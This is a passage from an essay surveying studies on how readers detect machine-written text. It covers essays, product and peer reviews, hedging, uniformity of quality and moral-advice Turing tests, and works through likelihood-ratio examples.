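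The students averaged 66.9 out of 100 and GPT-4 averaged 65.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The markers identified the author correctly 57% to 68% of the time. They tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, but students had written a third of the submissions that markers called "definitely AI".

Grades could have given the markers almost no help in identifying machine-written work. The standard deviation of scores was about 6 points in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge who called the lower-scoring submissions machine-written would be right about 54% of the time, compared with about 46% for a judge who suspected the higher-scoring ones. Most of the markers' success must therefore have come from something else. Yeadon and colleagues mention em dashes and numbered lists, which made markers more likely to suspect a machine.

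*Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) describes a study in which examiners failed to detect 94% of machine-written submissions and gave them significantly higher grades than real students' work. It also describes two experiments in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably identify ChatGPT's texts. The experienced teachers were slightly more accurate, but both groups were too confident.

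In the examination study, the machine-written scripts earned high grades and mostly went undetected. The group averages don't show whether the best of these scripts were less likely to be caught than the mediocre ones. That would require comparing the grades of the scripts that examiners caught with the grades of those they missed. Still, examiners seem to have rewarded excellence rather than treated it as a warning sign, because otherwise they should have caught far more than 6% of the machine scripts.

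### Praise in consumer reviews

Online shoppers have long had reason to distrust glowing reviews, and they apply the same distrust to machines. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in Britain 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the rest. Readers told them apart with 50.8% accuracy. They called 35.8% of o1's reviews fake and 34.2% of the real ones, so a reader's suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

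Star ratings strongly affected these judgments. Readers tended to take enthusiastic reviews for fakes, so higher ratings went with lower accuracy on the real reviews (a correlation of −0.72) and higher accuracy on o1's (+0.75). Praise was a useless cue overall, because the real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and o1's averaged 3.9. A high rating was, if anything, slight evidence of a human author.

Readers may have learned to distrust praise from paid fake reviews, which are a different problem from machine authorship. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study which found that at least a tenth of product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake, most of them positive. People write many of these for money, which gives them a motive to praise. In this experiment, o1 was told to match the usual mix of ratings. But participants had to imagine that they worked for Amazon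 and were looking for "suspicious fake reviews", which would have brought paid praise to mind.

The experiment is a poor test of a chatbot's usual polish, because the researchers tried to remove it. Their prompt asked for a casual tone, reviews of varied length and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The o1 reviews averaged 0.76 mistakes and the real ones 1.12, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The machine reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, but lengths varied so much that this difference wasn't significant either.

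Meng and colleagues conclude that people find a flawless, enthusiastic review too good to be true. Their evidence is much stronger for enthusiasm than for flawlessness. Readers were somewhat better at recognising real reviews that contained mistakes, but with only 25 real reviews, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Length, praise and detail in peer reviews

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models write peer reviews of 1,000 papers from two large AI conferences and compared them with the original human reviews. This measures cue validity, since nobody had to guess who wrote each review. The counts of strengths and weaknesses come from the 2025 papers only.

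| Reviewer | Words | Strengths listed | Weaknesses listed | References to parts of the paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 532 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 898 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1,120 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 2.5 |

Every model wrote more than people did and listed more strengths. The models' overall ratings were also higher and less varied. But GPT-5 listed about three strengths for every four weaknesses, which is close to the human ratio of two to three. DeepSeek was the only model to list more strengths than weaknesses.

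GPT-5's thoroughness comes closer to idealized quality. Its reviews included 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had pointed out, and many others. But they were much harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

Lack of detail identifies some models but not others. DeepSeek and Gemma seldom mentioned a particular figure, table, section or equation. GPT-5 did so about as often per review as people, but its reviews were nearly three times as long, so it made only 1.7 references per 1,000 words, compared with 4.2 for people. Qwen's reviews had slightly more references per word than human reviews. OpenReviewer, a model specially trained to write reviews, was close to human reviewers on most measures.

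The use of stock praise varies just as much between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of papers from one of these conferences for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". The phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Such praise is therefore some evidence that Llama wrote a review rather than a human (a likelihood ratio of about 4.1), but very little evidence that GPT did (about 1.4).

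A better prompt can also remove the vagueness from machine reviews. In *PeerCheck* (2026), people with reviewing experience compared a human review of each paper with machine reviews from several kinds of prompt. They most often chose a review from an improved prompt as the most specific. Human reviews still led in faithfulness, meaning how accurately they described the paper. Faithfulness is harder to use as a cue, because a reader has to know the paper to judge it.

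All these comparisons probably understate the differences, because some of the "human" reviews may be partly machine-written. Żurawicki and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16.9% of reviews at leading AI conferences show signs of AI modification. In their own data, human reviews have become harder to read since ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if more reviewers were using chatbots.

### Do machines hedge more than people?

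In counts from student essays, human writers hedge more than machines do, although careful hedging has a reputation as a machine habit. Su and colleagues listed it as a machine cue in a prompt that asks for a verdict with reasons, which may be why it appears in their detector's explanations.

In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the national lottery. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.46. *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), their earlier comparison with British students, also found fewer hedges in ChatGPT's essays.

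The prompt may account for part of the gap, since it told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing and asked for a persuasive style. The students may also have marked their stance too often, perhaps through inexperience. Jiang and Hyland note that the students did so far more often than writers of published research articles do. A comparison with more practised writers might therefore show a smaller gap.

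*Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 published articles with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Hedges were among the most common ways of addressing the reader in both sets, but ChatGPT used linking words such as "however" and "therefore" about twice as often. Its articles were also shorter, at 1,000 to 2,000 words compared with about 7,300, so introductions and conclusions may have made up a larger share of them.

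The difference is most likely to reverse in feedback to students, where machines may hedge more than people. *Calibrated Generative AI as Meta-Reviewer* (2025) analysed 120 pieces of machine feedback on students' reviews of each other's work. The feedback consistently balanced praise with criticism and hedged its suggestions. But teachers soften criticism too, so this doesn't show that machines hedge more than teachers do.

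These counts don't measure whether a text takes a side. Readers who complain about hedging may be reacting to texts that set out both sides of a question in confident sentences but never say which is right. GPT-4's essays used few words of doubt, but they also used few words of certainty such as "clearly" and "indeed", with 3.05 per 1,000 words compared with 9.88 in the students' essays. They also hardly ever mentioned their author, doing so six times in total, compared with 250 times in the 145 student essays.

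## Is even quality better evidence than high quality?

Consistent quality can be better evidence of a machine than high quality, but mostly for someone who has several texts from the same source and can see how much their quality varies. Many people can write one good essay, but fewer may be able to write ten that are all about equally good.

### A worked example

Take an invented case in which a single number measures quality. Human texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Machine texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they are slightly better on average and about two-thirds of them fall between 0 and 1. If both follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio for a text of quality q is

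likelihood ratio = 2 × exp(q²/2 − 2(q − 0.5)²)

The 2 at the front is there because the machine curve is half as wide as the human one, so it is twice as tall at its peak.

| Quality of the text | Likelihood ratio for a machine |
|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.16 |

Only texts with quality scores between about −0.09 and 1.42 point to a machine. Both poor and excellent texts point to a person, because the machine's scores rarely fall that far from its average.

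This doesn't help much with a single text. The suspicious range contains 85% of the machine texts but also 46% of the human ones. If half the texts come from each source, a judge who calls everything in that range machine-written is right about 70% of the time. A judge who also suspects the excellent texts is still right 67% of the time. The ratio never exceeds 2.4, so if one text in ten comes from a machine, even the most suspicious quality raises the probability of machine authorship to only about 21%.

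Suppose ten texts from one source have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (dividing by ten, not nine). If the texts are independent, their ratios multiply to about 84. The narrow spread accounts for most of this, because the ratio would still be about 24 if human texts also averaged 0.5. Ten texts with the same average but a standard deviation of 1 would favour a human source by about 900 to 1.

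The figure of 84 depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Ten answers to similar assignments aren't independent, and if they carry only as much information as four independent texts, the ratio falls to about 6. The model of human writers may also be wrong. A standard deviation of 1 describes texts by many different people, but a human source would be one person, whose texts would vary less. If half of the human variance lies between writers and half within each writer's own work, the ratio for the ten texts falls from 84 to about 11. When one source in ten is a machine, that lowers the probability that this source is a machine from 90% to about 55%.

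### Do machine essays get more uniform grades?

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) reports how 111 German teachers rated essays from 0 to 6. Students writing in a second language and two versions of ChatGPT wrote the essays, which covered 90 topics. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), professional raters for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rated essays by ten models without being told that machines had written any. ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025) gives results for about 926,000 people who took the test.

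Three smaller or less direct comparisons are also useful. In *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence to enhance the writing*, 25 medical students wrote one paper without ChatGPT and one with it. *Examining the Threat of ChatGPT to the Validity of Short Answer Assessments* compared tutors' marks for 30 answers by ChatGPT and 10 by medical students. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) used a program to score the originality of 1,375 human essays and 1,000 machine essays.

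| Comparison | Human mean (standard deviation) | Machine or assisted mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| School essays, ChatGPT-4 | 3.69 (1.26) | 4.68 (1.11) |
| GRE essays, GPT-4o | 3.44 (0.87) | 4.67 (0.60) |
| Medical papers, students with ChatGPT | 46.45 (3.59) | 50.68 (2.03) |
| Medical short answers, ChatGPT | 2.38 (0.61) | 3.29 (0.96) |
| Originality of essays, AI | −0.02 (0.35) | 0.00 (0.53) |

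The spread was narrower for machine writing in the top three rows, though only slightly for the school essays. The short answers are a misleading exception because all ten student answers had earlier received a grade of 3 out of 5, so the researchers had in effect chosen them to be alike. The originality scores are an exception that is harder to dismiss. The study suggests that differences in prompts and settings made the machine essays more varied. In the Durham physics essays, students' and GPT-4's marks were about equally spread.

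In the GRE data, unlike in the invented example, excellent essays don't point to a person. Raters gave 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays the top score of 6, which only about 1% of test takers achieve (about 2% if 5.5 counts too, since the raters gave only whole numbers). GPT-4o's average was 1.4 human standard deviations above the test takers' average, so its scores reached the top of the scale despite their narrower range. Poor essays did strongly suggest a person, since about 63% of test takers score below 4, compared with 0.5% of GPT-4o's essays. But test takers have only 30 minutes, and people with more time would presumably do better.

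How uniform the essays' quality appears also depends on the grader. ETS's automated scorer gave 98% of the essays by GPT-4, an older model, a score of exactly 5, while Zhong and colleagues' human raters split them almost equally between 4 and 5.

Machine revision doesn't make essays more uniform in every respect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 1,375 human essays with AI-revised versions. The revised versions were of much higher quality and more uniform in some structural features, but they varied more in how many perspectives they considered and in how they moved between abstract and concrete points.

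### Similar answers from one model and from many

Texts can be equally good without being alike, so similarity is a separate clue, and there is stronger evidence for it. The blogger lcamtuf (2026), in *The 100,000 whys of AI*, searched Amazon for "100000 whys" and made a collage of about 150 children's book covers. Every cover in the top row has a roaring dinosaur in the upper left corner. A red-and-white rocket, a golden retriever and a lion recur elsewhere. Any one of these books could pass for a person's work, and the sameness shows only when they are side by side.

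The shared title is weaker evidence than the dinosaurs. The search would have found books with that title no matter who made them, and lcamtuf traces the title in a comment to a 1929 book that was popular in China. So many small coincidences across supposedly separate books make a common tool a plausible explanation, though publishers can also copy each other's covers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect in a controlled setting. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On their scale, near-identical texts score close to 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of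 the model Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

These numbers are less striking against a better baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they will score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

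Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline.

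Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. When asked for unusual uses of a fork or a book, the models scored 0.711 for originality and the people 0.696. But the models' lists were more alike, with an average distance of 0.459 between two models' lists and 0.738 between two people's. Part of this gap came from phrasing, since it shrank by about half when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers. The rest suggests that a judge who saw one list at a time would miss the clearest difference between the models and the people.

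The contrast also appears in fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum to compare stories by people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An automated method, which agreed with human judges 82% of the time, picked which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to a reference story. For most models, when one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method picked it 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. So a person's story was usually closer to a machine's story than to another person's, as one would expect if the models write something like an average of what people write.

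Some models are more repetitive than others. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) found Mistral 7B's output more uniform than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Prompts also affect repetition, though the evidence conflicts on how much. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid did little to improve their stories.

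Someone who has years of a writer's work can also look at how it changes. For *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) collected 6,086 texts by 412 researchers, bloggers and journalists, each with at least five years of writing. Three models each wrote a counterpart to every human text, with the same topic keywords and target length. A program could tell human from machine histories with 94% accuracy using only how irregularly 20 features, such as sentence length and sentiment, changed from year to year. Sentence length was the most useful feature.

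The models' vocabulary changed more than the human writer's in most comparisons, while their subject matter and emotional tone changed less. Showing the models summaries of their earlier output made little difference. But Cao and colleagues used the same version of each model for the whole period, and someone who switched to newer chatbots over the years might have produced more varied writing.

### Variation within one text

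A single text can also be even from one sentence to the next. People are often said to mix long and short sentences more than machines do, but Cao and colleagues' result concerns changes over years, so it can't confirm this. Short texts also give poor estimates of spread. The student essays that Herbold and colleagues used averaged 19 sentences. With that few sentences, an estimate of the standard deviation of sentence length would typically be off by about 17% by chance, even if the lengths followed a bell curve.

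Evidence on whether machine text is more evenly predictable than human text is mixed. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that *surprisal*, which is high when a language model gave a low probability to the word that came next, varied more in human texts. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proposes instead that human text flows smoothly and machine text has sharper spikes in *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next word.

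Machine text can vary less than human text in surprisal and still vary more in entropy. A person may choose an odd word where the model was almost certain of a different one, which raises surprisal but not entropy. A machine text may alternate between predictable stretches and words such as "however", after which the argument could go in several directions, so its entropy rises and falls even though few of its words are surprising. The claim that machine text is smoother is therefore too vague to test until the measure is specified.

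A text's variation also has to be judged against human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measures a model's departure from human style against the ordinary difference between two consecutive passages of human writing. This is a sensible precaution because people also change style as they write.

### Careful editors and single texts

Editors deliberately even out quality by correcting everyone's grammar, cutting the weakest passages and applying the same rules to every article, so a magazine's articles may vary little. If their quality had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, like that of the machine's texts in the worked example, the likelihood ratio would be 1 for any set of texts, however large.

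Editors are more likely to make unrelated writers equally correct than to give them the same plot or choice of dinosaur. House style is therefore a weaker explanation for shared content than for shared correctness, although a common assignment, template or source can also produce shared content. The fairest comparison is with older work from the same publication or earlier texts by the same writer. If the writing suddenly became less varied, that would show that something had changed, but the change might be a new editor.

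Even quality might also come from a chatbot that helped without writing the whole text. The medical students' marks became more uniform when they used ChatGPT. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike. Readers can't use narrow spread to tell this kind of help from full machine authorship.

An investigator with only one text can't measure how much the quality of its source's writing varies. A good essay of even quality may come from a machine, from a person who always writes like that, or from an erratic writer on a good day. The investigator can still guess the prompt, run it through several chatbots many times and see whether the text resembles the answers. A match is the strongest evidence when people respond to that prompt in many different ways, so a close match to a chatbot's plot would count for more than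 a shared use of a common comparison, such as time to a river.

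## Is moral advice recognised as machine-made because it is better?

Readers can find even a single passage suspiciously good. Moral advice is a useful case to study because people often prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's and can often tell which is which. They may recognise the chatbot's advice because it is better, but no experiment has yet shown this.

In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. Because a machine could fail by giving better answers than a person would, they added a comparative version. In this version, judges only say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave modified versions of both tests to the same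 people.

The researchers first asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Raters chose the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer. They corrected the grammar in both answers. They also deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way.

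The survey went to a sample chosen to resemble the adult population of the United States. Of the 299 complete responses, 286 remained after the researchers excluded people who failed simple checks. Participants first read the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written anything, and said which answer in each pair, if either, was better in ten respects. They then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and went through the pairs again to identify it.

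The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred its answer minus the number in which they preferred the student's. The last column, calculated from the lead, gives the accuracy participants would have had if they had always guessed that the answer they preferred was GPT-4's, and guessed at random when they had no preference.

| Question | GPT-4's lead over ten pairs | Accuracy from attributing the preferred answer to GPT-4 |
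|---|---:|---:|
| Which is more intelligent? | 2.96 | 64.8% |
| Which is more rational? | 2.40 | 62.0% |
| Which do you agree with more? | 2.10 | 60.5% |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| Which is more virtuous? | 1.17 | 55.9% |
| Which is fairer? | 1.12 | 55.6% |
| Which author is the better person? | 1.08 | 55.4% |
| Which is more compassionate? | −0.01 | 50.0% |

There was no clear difference in how emotional or biased the answers seemed.

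Participants correctly identified GPT-4's answer in about 71% of judgments, ranging from 58% for a case about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. The article's figure of 80.1% is the share of participants who were right about more than half of the ten pairs, not the share of correct judgments. About 38% of people would do that well by guessing at random.

### The argument from perceived superiority

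Aharoni and colleagues had correctly predicted the higher ratings, but they had also predicted that people would do no better than chance at identifying the source. They suggested afterwards that GPT-4's very superiority might have given it away. The argument needs three premises:

1. Participants thought GPT-4's answers were better.
2. They were aware of the difference, at least vaguely, when they guessed who had written each answer.
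3. They took better answers as a sign of a machine.

The blind ratings measured what participants thought of the answers and make it likely that they noticed a difference, since the same people read the same pairs twice. But the idea that they treated quality as a sign of a machine is inferred from the high ratings and successful guesses, and both could occur even if they didn't.

The size of GPT-4's lead suggests that participants also used something besides the quality of the answers. If everyone had always attributed the more intelligent answer to GPT-4, they would have been right about 65% of the time, but they were right 71% of the time. Combining several ratings might have given a result a little above 65%, but it's unlikely that every participant followed such a rule without exception.

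The comparison between types of offence also goes slightly against the argument. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral offences than for breaches of convention. If participants recognised GPT-4 by its quality, they should have done better on the moral offences, but they were right about 69.6% of the time on those and 72.5% on the breaches of convention. With five acts of each type, the difference could easily be due to the particular acts chosen.

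Quality alone didn't make people suspicious, either. Participants read ten of GPT-4's answers, and the researchers asked who they thought had written the answers before mentioning the chatbot. The listed options were all groups of students, so anyone who suspected a machine had to choose "some other source" and say so. Only seven participants (2.5%) did, while more than half said undergraduates.

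Participants' own explanations give the argument more support. In written comments, the most reliable theme was that the machine's answers seemed more rational and less emotional, which 68% of participants mentioned. Rationality was also one of the qualities on which GPT-4 had its largest leads. But people may think of machines as rational whether or not they admire the result, and calling an answer unemotional isn't always praise. On a checklist of differences, 70% of participants selected word choice, 70% length and 48% rationality. Grammar was selected by 37%, even though the researchers had corrected it. Participants gave all these explanations after learning about the chatbot, so the explanations may not describe how they actually decided.

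The data are public and allow a more direct check, which the article doesn't report. Some participants must have preferred the student's answer in a given pair. If people take better answers as a sign of a machine, those participants should have been more likely to mistake the student's answer for GPT-4's.

### Style and length

GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in length, which a reader could notice without judging the advice. They averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. They also varied less, from 331 to 467 characters, while the students' ranged from 192 to 560. Length may also have affected the quality ratings, because a longer answer can include more reasons.

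The wording differed as well. In the robbery scenario, the student wrote that the man had robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addiction, although nothing in the scenario indicates that the victim worked hard. GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and of "a cycle of addiction and harm". In this pair, 79% of participants correctly identified GPT-4's answer. They may have been impressed by its grasp of rights, or they may only have thought that the wording was unlike a student's.

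A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style, as its title states. If that is right, participants did think GPT-4's answers were better, but mainly because of how they were written. Style could then have led to the correct guesses in two ways:

- It made the advice seem better, and advice that good seemed machine-made.
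- It made the advice seem better and, separately, made it sound like a chatbot.

Only the first of these fits the argument from superiority. Both would lead people to attribute their preferred answers to GPT-4, so the check on the public data couldn't distinguish between them. It could only count against both, if people attributed their preferred answers to students instead.

The human answers used for comparison were also fairly weak. They were the best of a large set, but the students who wrote them were beginners in philosophy and wrote a few sentences each. If people recognise machine advice because it is better, they should find it harder to recognise next to very good human advice.

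### Competing with a newspaper ethicist

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column *The Ethicist* for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. They also often recognised which advice came from the machine. In the team's other study, 501 people compared explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with those of ordinary participants, and they too often recognised the machine's.

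GPT-4o got higher ratings than Appiah, so its advantage evidently didn't depend on a weak opponent. But it also used more moral and positive language than he did, which the researchers thought might explain part of that advantage. This language might also have helped people recognise GPT-4o's advice as machine-made.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the ratings. He sees no reason to trust a paid rater who reads an answer quickly and dislikes it over Appiah, who may have thought about it for a long time. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o gives better advice, but it is a weaker objection to the argument from superiority, which depends only on readers *thinking* that the machine's advice is better.

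In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after GPT-4's release. Their raters were members of the public, business students, and a small panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time, they found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they saw both and had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time.

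GPT-4 therefore did at least as well as Appiah even when it had an example of his style to imitate, though one example won't have made their styles identical. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged the advice and its delivery together. The study also measured only which advice people preferred, not whether anyone could recognise GPT-4 by the quality of its advice.

People didn't always prefer polished advice. In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues compared people who chose in principle between a human expert and an AI with people who had read the advice and knew its source. Reading the advice generally made people more willing to choose the AI, but it made them less willing on four dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear. On all four, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

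An earlier experiment is a more serious problem for the argument from superiority. As Meincke and colleagues describe it, Howe, Fay and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of professional columnists but couldn't tell the two apart. If people had consistently taken better advice as a sign of a machine, they should have been right more often than chance. Perhaps some did and others drew the opposite conclusion, or perhaps the difference in quality was too small to help much.

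Meincke and colleagues suggest that Aharoni's participants recognised GPT-4's answers because the model had not been told to write like a human expert. This explanation, based on style, fits these results at least as well as the idea that GPT-4's answers were better.

### Do people agree with answers they think are human?

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people to guess who had written an answer and to say whether they agreed with it. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family had answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a short justification. Some questions had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. Personal dilemmas involved more direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge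 to stop the boxcar.

New participants saw about 45 answers each, knew that some came from AI, and earned a small bonus for every correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% of the time with the newer one. Judging one answer at a time is harder than choosing between two, so under the usual assumptions about such tasks, the 71% that Aharoni and colleagues found with pairs corresponds to about 65% with single answers. The two studies therefore agree fairly well.

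Across both models, participants agreed more with the machine's answers to personal dilemmas than with people's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI. An invented example shows how both results can be true. It has 100 machine answers and 100 human ones, and participants identify 70% of each correctly.

| Who wrote the answer | Agreed, of those called AI | Agreed, of those called human | Agreed in total |
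|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine | 39 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 63 of 100 |
| Person | 12 of 30 | 44 of 70 | 56 of 100 |
| Both | 51 of 100 | 68 of 100 | |

These readers agree more often with the machine's answers than with people's, whichever label they give them. They also agree more often with answers they call human, regardless of who wrote them. Agreement is therefore highest, at 24 of 30, for the machine answers they mistake for human ones.

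Garcia and colleagues see the same pattern in their data and explain it as favouritism towards people. The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks, because neither model's answers clearly show both parts of it. On personal dilemmas, the preference for machine answers was statistically significant only for the newer model, and the lower agreement with supposed AI answers was significant only for the older one.

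Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the argument from superiority. If people took good answers as a sign of a machine, we would expect them to attribute the answers they agreed with to AI, but overall they did the reverse. The argument could still be right for two reasons. First, agreement isn't the same as perceived quality, since a reader can admire a justification and still reject its conclusion. Second, participants may have suspected AI because an answer was impressive, and then rejected the answer because of that suspicion. Meincke and colleagues found a similar effect when they labelled the advice. People chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when they didn't know its source and 46.8% when they did.

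### Signs that have little to do with quality

Garcia and colleagues' participants tended to attribute an answer to AI if it was long, had no typos or lacked first-person pronouns. With the models' original answers, none of these features predicted whether participants agreed with the answer. Readers can evidently use a feature to identify a machine without thinking better of the advice. First-person pronouns were a valid cue here, unlike in the self-descriptions Jakesch and colleagues studied, because people did use them more often than the models.

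To test these cues, the researchers had the newer model rewrite the older model's answers, keeping each one under 120 characters, making occasional spelling mistakes and imitating examples by people. Participants then found the machine answers harder to identify, and their accuracy on personal dilemmas fell below 60%, though it was still better than chance. Typos were about equally common in the human and rewritten machine answers, but participants still treated them as a sign that a person had written the answer.

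The rewriting also removed the preference for machine answers on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues think this probably shows that the quality of the language affects whether people accept a moral judgment. But cutting an answer to 120 characters may remove some of its reasons as well as its polish, and either loss could explain the change.

The researchers also trained a program to predict participants' responses from the words in each answer, and measured which words affected the predictions most. The word "appropriate" was a strong sign of AI, and participants used it as a cue. The models used it often because they repeated the questions, which were about whether an act was appropriate. This is a habit, like the overuse of certain words that Russell and colleagues' expert readers noticed, and it doesn't make the advice any better.

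The findings on cost-benefit words are even harder to reconcile with the idea that people recognise machine advice because it is better. Participants disagreed more with answers that used words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths". In the rewritten answers, "save" and "sacrificing" also made them suspect AI. So participants tended to reject some of the language they associated with machines. They may have expected a machine to weigh costs and benefits, but the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and on personal dilemmas the newer model was less willing.

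Garcia and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, using models that were already dated. Newer chatbots may not repeat the question so mechanically, and the researchers say the accuracy figures and the preferences need testing again. They expect the favouritism towards people to last longer, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model writes.

### Changing the quality and keeping the style

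To settle the question, an experiment would have to change how good the advice seems without changing its length or style. Researchers could write a stronger and a weaker version of the same answer. In the robbery case, the stronger version might say that the robber threatened the victim's life, and the weaker one that he made the victim late for work. Both would condemn the robbery, so that readers couldn't prefer one version for its verdict.

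One group of participants would rate the answers without knowing that AI might be involved, to confirm that the stronger versions seemed better. Another group would see one version of each answer and guess who wrote it. The groups need to be separate because rating and guessing could influence each other.

| How readers use quality | Guesses of "machine" for the stronger version |
|---|---|
| They take it as a sign of a machine | More than for the weaker version |
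| They ignore it and go by style | About the same |
| They credit people with work they like, as readers of poetry often do | Fewer than for the weaker version |

The experiment would work even if people had written all the answers, because it measures whether readers take quality as a sign of machine authorship, not whether it is one. Including machine answers would show whether readers treat quality differently when the style already suggests a chatbot. The researchers could also vary how polished the answers are while keeping the reasons the same, to compare the effect of style with that of quality.

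A test that matched answers in style would need many dilemmas. Accuracy varied from 58% to 82% across Aharoni and colleagues' ten pairs, so the peculiarities of a few answers could easily hide a modest effect, however many people took part. The match in style would also never be perfect. Aharoni and colleagues point out that readers partly judge a message's quality by its choice of words, and a better reason may need more precise words.

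Comparing two levels of quality might not be enough to show whether readers use quality to identify machine-made advice. Readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study took nonsense as a sign of a machine, so very bad advice might arouse as much suspicion as very good advice. An experiment that compared only those extremes could find no difference even if readers were judging by quality. Adding advice of middling quality would reveal this, because readers would suspect a machine least often there.

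## Do readers of poetry take quality as a sign of a person or of a machine?
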